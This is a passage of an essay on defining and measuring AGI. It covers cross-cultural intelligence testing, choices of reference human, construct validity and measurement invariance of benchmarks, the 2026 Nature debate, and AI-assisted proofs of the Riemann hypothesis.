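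The wise answer was wrong by the researchers' standard, which required the answer the participants considered foolish. These participants could evidently sort by category, so a low score would have measured their opinion of the task more than their ability. But this is an anecdote from 1968, so it can't show how many other Kpelle could have done the same.

The categories also vary between cultures. Cole, Gay and colleagues (1971) point out that calling an eagle a land animal would be wrong for an Anglo-American child but not for an Osage child.

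In *Culture and Thought*, Cole and Scribner (1974) report more systematic evidence that Scribner collected from several groups of Kpelle. She asked each person to sort 25 objects, which could be grouped by category or by use. For example, a needle, scissors and a shirt belong to different categories, but people use a needle and scissors to make a shirt. Each person repeated the sorting until they made the same groups twice in a row.

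High-school students nearly always sorted by category. Adults who had never been to school and couldn't read mostly did so too if they had paid jobs or lived in a village on a road. Category sorting was much less common in a village five hours from the nearest road. Schooling therefore can't be the only cause, and contact with towns and paid work may have a similar effect.

When Scribner asked people to explain their piles, high-school students named the category, while 70% of the remote villagers gave reasons that had nothing to do with the objects, such as "I like them this way". A test that scored these explanations would have shown a larger gap between the groups than one that scored only the piles.

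Small changes to a test can also reveal abilities that the original version didn't show. Cole and Scribner describe a study of Mano rice farmers, also in Liberia, who were worse than schoolchildren at finding a second way to sort cards with triangles and squares. When they sorted bowls of rice instead, the farmers did about as well as the schoolchildren had with the cards.

Greenfield had a similar experience in Senegal, where she poured water from a short, wide beaker into a tall, thin one and asked unschooled Wolof children whether the amount had changed. They didn't answer when she asked why they thought so, but when she asked why the water was the same, or more, or less, they gave reasons as articulate as those of Swiss children. An examiner who kept to the original wording would have concluded that they couldn't explain their reasoning.

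### Tests that depend on school

Psychologists have often treated tests of executive function, the abilities people use to control their attention and behaviour, as culture-free. Executive function is one of the ten faculties on DeepMind's list. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of “executive function”*, gave standard tests of it to 283 children and teenagers. Some lived in the UK, and others lived in Bolivia, where they went to school but often shared no language with their teachers. The rest came from the Kunene region, on the border of Namibia and Angola, where some went to a good school and others to none.

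In one test, a child sorts cards by colour and then has to switch to sorting the same cards by shape. Nearly all the UK children could switch by age five. Among children over ten, the number who kept using the old rule was:

- none in the UK
- one of 41 schooled children in Kunene
- six of 31 in Bolivia
- seven of 20 unschooled children in Kunene

At least 90% of each group had sorted correctly by the first rule, so most children understood the task. The groups also differed in a memory test, where 27 of 76 children in the UK could repeat a list of more than four words, compared with seven of 207 elsewhere.

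This matters for AGI because *A Definition of AGI* uses a similar card-sorting test to measure adaptation, and GPT-5 got no credit for it. Some capable adults might also get no credit. Kroupin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which unschooled Kpelle adults tried to sort cards in three different ways. All of them found one way, but 35% did not find a second and 84% did not find a third, even with unlimited time.

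Taken at face value, the children's results would mean that a third of the older unschooled children in Kunene had less mental control than British five-year-olds. Kroupin and colleagues think this unlikely, because ten-year-olds there look after livestock and younger siblings. They imagine a psychologist from the Himba, a herding people in the region, who tests children in Boston by asking them to guide a small herd through a day of grazing. The Boston children would do terribly. They would do better at a herding video game, but it would still test a skill they hardly need.

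Niebaum (2026), in *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, reanalysed the same data and found more value in the tests. Older children generally scored higher in all three groups outside the UK. Within each of the two schooled groups, children with higher scores tended to do better at reading and mathematics, and many of these links remained after Niebaum allowed for years of schooling. He concludes that the tests measure something both universal and culturally specific.

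The two findings are compatible, because a test can rank children fairly within a village and still be a poor way to compare them with children in Nottingham. Niebaum's evidence also comes from school subjects, so it doesn't show whether the tests predict who will be good at handling goats.

Local skills may not predict school skills. *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (Sternberg, 2001) reports a study that tested 85 children in a village in western Kenya on their knowledge of herbal medicines, which the villagers consider important. Children who knew more about the herbs did no better on academic tests, and on some they did worse. If a definition of AGI relies on tests of only one kind of knowledge, we can't assume that a system that passes them also has the other kind.

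Societies also disagree about what intelligence is. Greenfield cites research in Kenya in which parents called a child intelligent for doing the necessary chores without being told. The psychologist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that intelligence tests reflect current cultural values. High-school students now pass calculus, which hardly anyone could do a few hundred years ago, but he doesn't think this makes them more intelligent than their ancestors.

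*Making Intelligence (2022)* discusses a proposal to avoid these disputes by studying g, the general factor, which researchers can find statistically without deciding which abilities a society should value. That may work for studying people, but even if g appeared in every society, somebody would still have to decide which tasks an AGI must be able to do, such as calculus or herding goats.

### Knowing a custom and following it

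"Cultural competence" can mean knowing facts about a culture, predicting its norms or taking part in it. Suppose dinner guests in some city arrive an hour after the time on the invitation. Someone who has read this in a guidebook knows a fact. Predicting norms is harder because it includes cases no guidebook covers, such as what the hosts would think of a guest who came on time but brought two cousins. To take part, a guest has to arrive at the right moment, notice when hosts are strict about time, and smooth things over after a mistake.

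A foreign anthropologist could be excellent at recalling facts about a culture and predicting how its members will behave but still be a tiresome guest, while a local teenager might be a welcome guest without knowing that there is a rule to follow.

On culture, *A Definition of AGI* mostly tests facts, giving two points for questions about current affairs and popular culture. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral, and suggest that others could adapt the tests to different languages and cultures. Until someone does, the "well-educated adult" in the definition is in practice an adult educated in the English-speaking world, and a system could earn full marks while knowing very little about how people live elsewhere.

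### What models know, and whose answers they give

*CulturalBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) tested language models on 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions, with topics from food to greetings. In the harder version, a model has to judge each of four possible answers as true or false, and it gets credit only if all four judgements are correct. People scored 92.4%, while the models scored between 28.7% and 61.5%, with OpenAI's GPT-4o doing best. Models did worse on questions about South America and the Middle East, and they often went wrong on questions with more than one right answer, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use.

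GPT-4o came out in 2024, so current models would probably do better. The human score of 92% comes from people answering about places they know. No one person could score that high on all 45 regions, and GPT-4o may well have known more about the whole set than any participant did.

Models have done better at predicting norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling and colleagues asked models how appropriate Americans would consider behaviour in 555 everyday situations. They measured how close each model and each human participant came to the average human rating. GPT-4.5 came closer than every participant. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of people and GPT-5 beat 97.8%.

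This is impressive, but the comparison favours the models, because a man who sees nothing wrong with singing in a library counts as inaccurate even if he knows that others would object. The models' errors also tended to be alike, which suggests that some norms are hard to learn from text. The study covers only one country, which probably featured more than any other in the models' training text.

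A model can have information about many cultures and still give answers typical of one. *Which Humans?* (Atari et al., 2023) compared GPT's answers to an international survey of values with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's (correlation −0.70). *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao et al., 2024) compared five versions of GPT with survey data from 107 countries and territories. All five gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

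Tao and colleagues also told the models to answer as a person from a particular country. With GPT-4 and later versions, this brought the answers closer to the local ones for 71% to 81% of the countries and territories. The models could evidently match other cultures better than their usual answers did, so the result of an evaluation depends on whether it includes this instruction. In ordinary use, though, a woman in Jordan who wants advice about her mother-in-law is unlikely to tell the model to answer as a Jordanian.

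These studies don't test whether a machine can take part in a culture. An adult who moves abroad is often bad at this for the first year and much better by the third, so a fair test for a machine might also allow time to learn. Researchers could invent a community with its own greetings, debts and taboos, ask people to play its members, and measure how many weeks a machine needs before the players stop noticing its mistakes. Human newcomers could take the same test. Prior knowledge of real cultures would help both humans and machines somewhat, but neither could have memorised the invented customs in advance.

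### One score, several reference humans

Most people know one or two cultures well and very little about the rest. A machine that knows a moderate amount about all of them is therefore hard to compare with "a human". *Pathways to AGI* finds the same problem in companies' definitions. Microsoft describes AGI as matching human performance at all tasks, OpenAI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and Google as being at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. None of these definitions specifies whether the comparison is with the best person at each task, a random person, an average person or humanity as a whole.

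*A Definition of AGI* compares AI with a well-educated adult. This standard is easy to use because evaluators don't have to test any humans, but people with different ideas of a good education will disagree about what it requires.

Comparing a system with the median person tested at least uses a real human, but the result depends on who takes part, and volunteers near a university or a test centre are seldom typical. *Neuroanthropology's We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough? (2010)* summarises a well-known argument that psychologists had mostly studied people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, who tend to be outliers in visual perception, spatial reasoning and ideas of fairness, among other things.

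A representative sample avoids the problem of relying on volunteers, but researchers still have to decide which population it should represent. DeepMind's protocol calls for adults with at least an upper secondary education. A sample of all the world's adults would include many people who left school earlier or never went, and a machine would outperform them more easily at algebra than at growing rice. The lowest general level in DeepMind's earlier scheme instead uses an "unskilled human" as the standard.

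The most demanding comparisons are with a top expert in each subject or with all of humanity's experts together. No individual meets either standard across many subjects. Humanity's Last Exam comes close to setting the second standard.

Comparing one machine with a group may be less odd than it seems, because some societies already think of knowledge as something a group has. When Greenfield interviewed Maya girls in Chiapas, Mexico, about weaving, she planned to question each girl separately. The families expected mothers to answer for their daughters and relatives to work out the answers together, and would have found it strange to test one girl alone to find out what anyone knew.

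An invented example shows how much the choice of human can matter. A test has 100 questions about everyday customs, 25 from each of four regions. A typical adult gets 90% of the questions about their own region right and 30% of the others, for a score of 45 (22.5 + 22.5). A well-educated adult does equally well on their own region and gets 45% of the other questions right, for about 56. A leading expert gets 95% and 70%, for about 76. Four typical adults, one from each region, score 90 together if each answers only the questions about their own region.

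A machine gets 95% of the questions right for the first region, 80% for the second, 60% for the third and 45% for the fourth. Its average score is 70%.

| Reference human (all numbers invented) | Score | Does the machine's 70 reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adult from any region | 45 | Yes |
| Well-educated adult | 56 | Yes |
| Leading expert on customs | 76 | No |
| Four locals together | 90 | No |

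Its makers could truthfully advertise that it knows more about the world's customs than a well-educated adult, even though it knows half as much about life in the fourth region as the people who live there.

The score also depends on the mix of questions. If 70 questions came from the first region and ten from each of the others, the machine's score would rise to 85 even though the machine hadn't changed. A typical adult from the first region would score 72, and one from any other region would score 36. A company that wrote the test in its own region and hired local people for comparison would probably not notice the problem.

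### Whether "human-level" means anything

*The Relativity of AGI* concludes from differences of this kind that "human-level intelligence" can't define AGI. There is no agreed set of tasks or way to combine abilities, and no fixed amount of time or equipment. The paper adds that people aren't general in any formal sense, because their abilities fit a narrow range of surroundings and cultures. It therefore calls the phrase a "sociological comparison".

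The argument is right about the phrase on its own, but a comparison that depends on a group can still be useful. What counts as tall differs between a primary school and a basketball team, but height is real in both. Once a definition specifies the people, the tasks and the conditions, the comparison is true or false like any other claim. In the invented example, everyone can agree that the machine scored 70 and that this is higher than a well-educated adult's score.

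The choice of reference human makes no difference in extreme cases. A pocket calculator isn't human-level no matter whom it is compared with, and a machine that outdid the best people of every culture at everything they do would be human-level by any comparison. The choice matters for systems between these extremes, which include every leading model today. A claim that such a system is "human-level" needs to name the reference group, or two honest people will interpret it differently.

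The claim that people aren't general is only partly convincing. A Boston child can't herd, and many Kpelle farmers didn't re-sort cards. But the Kpelle who went to high school sorted objects much as the researchers expected, and the same Boston child, raised in Kunene, would presumably know about goats. People can learn whichever culture they are born into, and often a second one later. This capacity is much more general than any of the skills it produces, but a test of those skills at one moment doesn't measure it.

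### Standards that exclude most people

Some critics think that any definition of general intelligence should include most humans, since people are the standard example of it. A definition that requires Einstein's abilities fails this condition, and even one that requires a well-educated adult's abilities would exclude most people in history, including nearly all the Kpelle farmers.

Defenders of strict standards reply that the critics overlook why people care about AGI. Many of the hopes and fears concern machines that could do new science or replace whole professions, and the average person can do neither. On this view, a definition that most humans meet would lead people to declare AGI too early, before machines had the abilities behind those hopes and fears.

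Both sides are right, because they use the word for different purposes. A test of whether a machine has general intelligence at all shouldn't require anything that ordinary people lack. But someone who wants to know when machines could run a laboratory needs the expert standard, even though most people would fail it. Confusion starts when someone sets the pass mark at the level of an expert and then describes a machine that misses it as less intelligent than a human.

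One suggested compromise is to compare the machine with a median person who has had suitable training, perhaps for a month, and to give the machine the same training if it needs it. Most adults in the world don't know the rules of chess, but most could play a passable game after a few weeks, so the standard could include chess without excluding them. This is also fairer across cultures, because it gives less weight to what people happened to learn as children. The children from Boston, for example, would get some practice at herding goats before being tested on it. However, a month is too short to learn surgery or a new language, and a longer period would make the test very expensive.

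## Whether a score means the same for a machine as for a person

A driving test takes less than an hour, and the examiner watches only a few manoeuvres, such as parking, reversing and joining a busy road. The examiner doesn't check whether the driver can recognise someone in a dinosaur costume as a pedestrian, or follow a police officer who waves cars onto the wrong side of the road. Practically every adult can do both, but a self-driving car might be unable to do either, even if it parks better than any human candidate.

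An examiner who watches a self-driving car park itself can conclude that it can park. When a person parks equally well, the examiner can conclude much more, because the person also has many years' experience of seeing, walking and dealing with other people. Anyone who gives a machine an exam written for people, and concludes more than that it can answer such questions, is assuming that the machine has similar background abilities.

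### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe it for AI benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the ability in question. Researchers can check it in several ways, which also apply to a driving test:

- **Content validity:** the test covers all the important parts of the ability. A driving test without motorways or darkness has gaps.
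- **Predictive validity:** the results predict later performance. People who pass easily should have fewer accidents than people who barely pass.
- **Convergent validity:** the results agree with other tests of the same ability, such as one in a driving simulator.
- **Discriminant validity:** the results don't agree too closely with tests of something else. If the calmest candidates always got the best marks, the test might mostly measure calmness.

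AI researchers often skip such checks. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences up to 2024 and found 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models, which 29 experts then reviewed. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

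Only 32% of the papers compared their results with a human baseline. The others could rank models against one another but couldn't support a claim that a model was at human level without further evidence.

One of the review's examples is AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. This hardly matters for human contestants, since anyone who can solve the problems can also do long multiplication on paper.

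The percentages are approximate because they depend partly on the reviewers' judgement, and two people reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately often. The review also does not cover later tests such as ARC-AGI-3, whose designers took more care than most in making human comparisons.

### Measurement invariance

A test can be valid for one group and not for another. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. A heart-rate monitor that reads zero on a robot arm doesn't show that the robot is dead, and the SAT is unsuitable for young children because its makers designed it for older teenagers.

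A test has measurement invariance if its results relate to the ability in the same way in every group it compares. The formal condition is:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the test result, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the ability, y is a particular level of that ability, and g is the group, here people or machines. F gives the probabilities of the possible results. According to the equation, once we know a test-taker's ability, learning whether it is a person or a machine shouldn't change the result we expect.

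Researchers often use a simpler version, in which score = α + λ × ability + random error. α is the average score of a test-taker with no ability, and λ, the loading, is the amount the score rises for each unit of ability. Suppose that α is 10 and λ is 0.8 for people, but α is 50 and λ is 0.4 for machines, perhaps because machines have seen many similar questions. If we ignore random error, a person who scores 74 has an ability of 80, since 10 + 0.8 × 80 = 74. A machine with the same score has an ability of only 60, since 50 + 0.4 × 60 = 74.

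Nobody can observe the ability directly, so researchers estimate the loadings from how answers vary together within each group, as they have done with personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises one study in which three language models answered a standard questionnaire. The models tended to agree even with statements that contradicted each other, and their answers didn't form the five groups of traits found in people's answers.

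An average score can hide this problem. Suppose a model rates both "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet" 4 out of 5. The second answer is scored in reverse, as 2, so the model averages 3, close to the typical human score. Someone looking only at the average would conclude that the model had an ordinary personality.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on human tests of sexism, racism and morality with how the models behaved in practical tasks. The scores didn't match the behaviour, and in some cases models with better scores behaved worse.

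Tests of ability are less vulnerable to a model's tendency to agree with statements, because agreeing doesn't solve an equation. But they can still measure different things in people and models. Raven's Progressive Matrices, which measured reasoning in people, largely measured how well some models could perceive the images. LLaMA2 did well on the faux pas test apparently because the answer it usually gave happened to be correct.

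### Why a few questions are enough for people

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why exams work for people and when they would fail for machines. A teacher can't test a pupil's understanding of haiku on every possible poem, but a few questions are enough because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. A pupil who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake every time.

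The formal argument, in slightly simplified notation, is:

- X is the set of everything a question could be about, such as all possible poems.
- An interpretation is a rule that labels each member of X as a correct or incorrect example of the concept. One interpretation, f*, is right.
- H is the set of interpretations that people might have, and M is the set that language models might have.
- A keystone is a minimal set of questions that only f* answers correctly, out of all the interpretations in H.

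Suppose H has only three members: the correct rule, the 5-8-5 rule, and the belief that any three-line poem is a haiku. A single question about a 5-8-5 poem is a keystone, because everyone with either false belief will call it a haiku. Now suppose a machine accepts only poems that closely resemble ones in its training data. It correctly rejects the 5-8-5 poem, but it also rejects valid new haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake Potemkin villages.

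They conclude that keystones are valid for machines if M and H are the same. That condition is stricter than necessary. Machines could have fewer kinds of misunderstanding than people, or different ones, as long as the questions catch them all. But an examiner can't know that the questions catch them all without studying how machines go wrong.

The exam score is still meaningful, because a model that gets 95% on a random sample of Advanced Placement questions should get about 95% on another sample of the same kind. The argument is about what else the model can do, which is usually what people want to know.

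To measure how often models fail in this way, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven of them to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. The "potemkin rate" is the share of wrong answers when using these concepts. For classification, the researchers doubled this share so that guessing would score 1.

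| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | About 28%, compared with 50% for guessing |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that it didn't.

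Another experiment needed no human graders. When a model answered a question from a popular knowledge test correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and later mark its own answers. Its marks disagreed with its answers about 31% of the time. The researchers double this figure and report a rate of 0.62. They call it a lower bound because the test misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then marks it as right. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then rejected its own answer.

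The main weakness of these experiments is that no group of people did the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that someone who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. But most teachers have met students who can recite a definition and can't use it, so a correct definition may not show understanding even in people. People also failed half of the altered theory-of-mind stories, which is a reason to test them on these tasks too.

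The researchers partly answer this by also requiring models to classify some examples correctly to pass the keystone. This helped only modestly. But their standard for understanding was ten more correct answers, and a model that is right 90% of the time gets ten in a row only about 35% of the time.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. The formal argument doesn't depend on the rates, but it does require examiners to learn which mistakes machines make. Those mistakes can change with each generation of models, as they did on the altered stories, so questions that exposed one model's misunderstandings may not expose the next one's.

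### A general factor in machines

Another way to compare people and machines is to see whether their scores have the same structure. In people, the general factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores. A 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac found an even stronger general factor in language models, and two 2026 studies found the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used a large sample of models, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* followed a small sample over time.

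| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Scores rise together partly because newer models tend to be better at everything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removed this trend by comparing each model with the score expected for its release date, and the factor still explained 77%. Scores could also rise together because models learn from much of the same text and developers work to improve their results on well-known benchmarks.

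A strong general factor does not mean that models have the same general ability as people. Athletes who run well also tend to jump and lift well, because all three depend on fitness. Faster vehicles might also accelerate and tow better, because all three depend on the engine. A statistician could find a general factor in both groups, but it would reflect fitness in the athletes and the engine in the vehicles.

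Some psychologists doubt that the general factor is a single ability even in people. Scores on two tests can be similar because the tests draw on some of the same smaller skills, even if no single ability causes success in both. The same could be true of models. Ilić and Gignac interpret the factor they found in models as achievement rather than intelligence, since it resembles acquired knowledge and they saw little evidence of fluid ability.

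The strong factor also causes a problem of discriminant validity. If ten benchmarks mostly rank models the same way, they provide much less evidence of breadth than ten tests of separate abilities would. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* draws a similar conclusion and proposes tests of more basic mental tasks.

The factor may be weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length. The later figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence at most. Scores on a different pair of tests, one of programming and one of difficult general knowledge, had a correlation of just 0.04.

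Even a very strong general factor in models' scores doesn't reflect abilities that all the models lack, just as the factors found in people leave out what everyone can do. An employer can infer from a graduate's transcript that the graduate will remember yesterday's meeting, but the general factor doesn't support the same inference about a machine.

### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that machines have already reached general intelligence. They start by informally defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. The four researchers work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science at the University of California San Diego.

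Their best argument is about fairness. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we judge their intelligence from conversation and from how they solve problems. No single test settles the question, but the evidence accumulates. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their claim that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have already provided. If a new colleague could discuss law, write a program and solve an olympiad problem, we would accept that they had general intelligence without further proof.

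Chen and colleagues divide the evidence into three tiers, as Erika Johnson describes in an article for their university. The lowest is basic literacy and ordinary conversation, about the level of the Turing test, which GPT-4.5 had passed. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They thought leading models had reached the first two, and that requiring the third for general intelligence would exclude nearly all humans.

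They also reject the objection that models learn too slowly. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who reached it in a year. This is true of chess, but Chollet would reply that the slower player may need another ten years to learn the next game.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature*, and Marcus published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They mainly argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, even in pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason about people as humans can.

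Chen and colleagues have a good answer to the pigeon example. The pigeons could do one task, whereas language models can do thousands, and success becomes harder to attribute to a narrow trick as the range of tasks grows.

The reply also gives a more recent example that is harder to dismiss. Researchers asked people and language models to judge the reliability of news sources, and the models' final ratings often agreed with people's. But when the evidence on a political source was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while models tended to give firm verdicts. A test that recorded only the ratings would not have shown this difference.

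The paper presents this example as evidence of a different process, but it also supports the reply that better tests are needed, because the difference showed in behaviour as soon as the researchers looked at confidence as well as ratings. The paper's medical example, in which models gave accurate answers even with key information missing, supports the case for better tests too. If a doctor diagnosed patients correctly without the necessary information, an examiner would suspect that something was wrong with the questions.

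The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, gave probably the best reply to the argument about fairness. He pointed out that when we judge another person, we already know that they have a human brain and aren't getting the answers from a phone. In a shop, we can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if we learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitations. It isn't biased to demand more evidence from a machine whose makers trained it to produce human-like text.

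Chen and colleagues face the same problem as the driving examiner. They are right that the behaviour they report would be impressive in anyone. But they need another argument to draw conclusions about tasks nobody has tested, because when we draw such conclusions about a person, we rely on what we know about other people.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) make a related objection in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, which now includes a response to Chen and colleagues. They argue that a series of tests can establish general intelligence only if each one measures what its users think it measures, so adding more tests doesn't fix invalid ones. One of their examples, low single-digit scores on ARC-AGI-2, is out of date because the best models have since nearly mastered that test.

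They also separate human-level intelligence (thinking as well as people do) from human-like intelligence (thinking the way people do). This distinction clarifies much of the exchange in *Nature*. If AGI means human-level intelligence, a machine's different way of thinking matters only if it leads to worse results somewhere, but if AGI means human-like intelligence, no list of results could be enough to show that a machine has it.

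Vannacci (2026) objects in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that we don't fully understand how people think, but we do know that language models work by predicting the next piece of text. He considers this a sufficient explanation of what the models do, and would accept a claim of AGI only if a system's behaviour could not be explained by its known mechanism. No machine could meet this standard, because everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't explain how it finds the right next step in a difficult proof, just as knowing that neurons send signals doesn't explain how a mathematician finds it.

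### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of a machine behaving like a person through a different process. Suppose programmers write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly, and store them all in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It could pass an hour-long Turing test without working anything out. Block concluded that the machine would be no more intelligent than a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers.

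One objection is that nobody could build a machine that stores every possible conversation. If the person could say any of a million things at each of 20 turns, the machine would need to store 10¹²⁰ conversations, but the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that handles long, unpredictable conversations must therefore work out most of its replies instead of looking them up.

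Maudlin uses the same example and thinks its size is irrelevant. Once we accept that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, how large that system must be is an open question. He says language models have shown that it can be much smaller than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

Block's machine is a strong objection to any operational definition that defines intelligence as passing a test. Morris and colleagues, who define AGI by its capabilities alone, would have to call the machine AGI if its table covered enough tasks. The machine is a much weaker objection to treating behaviour as evidence of intelligence. A shopkeeper can reasonably accept most banknotes even though fakes are possible, and Block's machine is less of a worry than fake notes because its table would have to be larger than the universe.

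The lookup machine in the thought experiment can only give answers that somebody has already put into it, so a better test would use questions that nobody has answered.

### Mathematical discoveries as evidence

Unsolved mathematical problems are questions of this kind. When Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote their reply, AI had solved some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They gave two reasons not to be impressed. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they wrote that these results mostly came from quickly searching through and recombining known techniques. They added that some Erdős problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them, not because they were especially deep.

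In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

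The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several independent programs checked the steps.

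This kind of check avoids the problems with human exams, because a proof is valid whoever wrote it. Nobody has to assume that Claude resembles a person, and the checkers would catch a false step however fluently it was written. Claude also couldn't have memorised the proof from its training data, because there was no proof to memorise.

The argument about obscure problems therefore fails for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 160 years. This result can also be taken more seriously than earlier ones because the problem was much less likely to be a lucky selection. If AI systems try hundreds of open problems and solve a few, those few may just happen to suit machines. But *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that people had named this problem in advance more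 often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

The argument about recombination is harder to test, because nobody has yet written a version of the claimed proof that people can read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects the early reactions. According to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio described the proof as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which sounds like large-scale recombination, but other mathematicians were already discussing what its new ideas might make possible.

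But people also do mathematics by recombining known techniques. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s combined methods that many other mathematicians had developed, and hardly anyone thought less of it for that reason. If recombining known techniques is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then a system that can only recombine is not seriously limited in mathematics. Critics could still say that the process differs from human thought, but they would need to explain what this difference prevents the system from achieving.

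The result is less clear as evidence about Claude alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler area of mathematics to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work took months. The human guidance was a test condition, like a harness, and most people who want to prove a theorem don't have access to an expert number theorist for months. But Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. AI mathematics therefore does not generally depend on expert guidance.

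The proof is at least a candidate for Chen and colleagues' highest tier, which in February they thought no model had reached. It doesn't add much to their case, because they never considered that tier necessary for general intelligence.

It also does little to answer their opponents' broader objection. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote that models lacked persistent goals, were unreliable when evidence was uncertain, and transferred skills poorly between subjects. A mathematical proof has a fixed goal and a way to check every step, so success with one is weak evidence of competence at work that has neither. Claude's part in the proof doesn't show whether it would admit uncertainty about a news source or learn an unfamiliar job.

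If a person had done the same work, we would also expect them to be able to follow a film, learn a colleague's name and remember the proof the following week. People who can do advanced number theory can nearly always do these things, so nobody tests for them. To find out whether Claude can do them, an examiner would have to test each one.

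## What tests of human-like ability leave out

Few tests measure whether Claude remembers a proof a week later, because most tests finish on the day they start. Designers leave out some abilities because they are slow or expensive to measure, and others because they don't consider them part of intelligence. Omitting an ability for convenience weakens any claim based on the score, while omitting it on principle weakens the claim only if the designers are wrong about what intelligence includes.

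### Learning that lasts for weeks

New employees often take months to become useful. They find out which client pays late and why last year's plan failed, and they get better at the work itself. A six-month test of whether an AI model can learn in this way would be expensive, and the developer would probably have replaced the model before the results came out.

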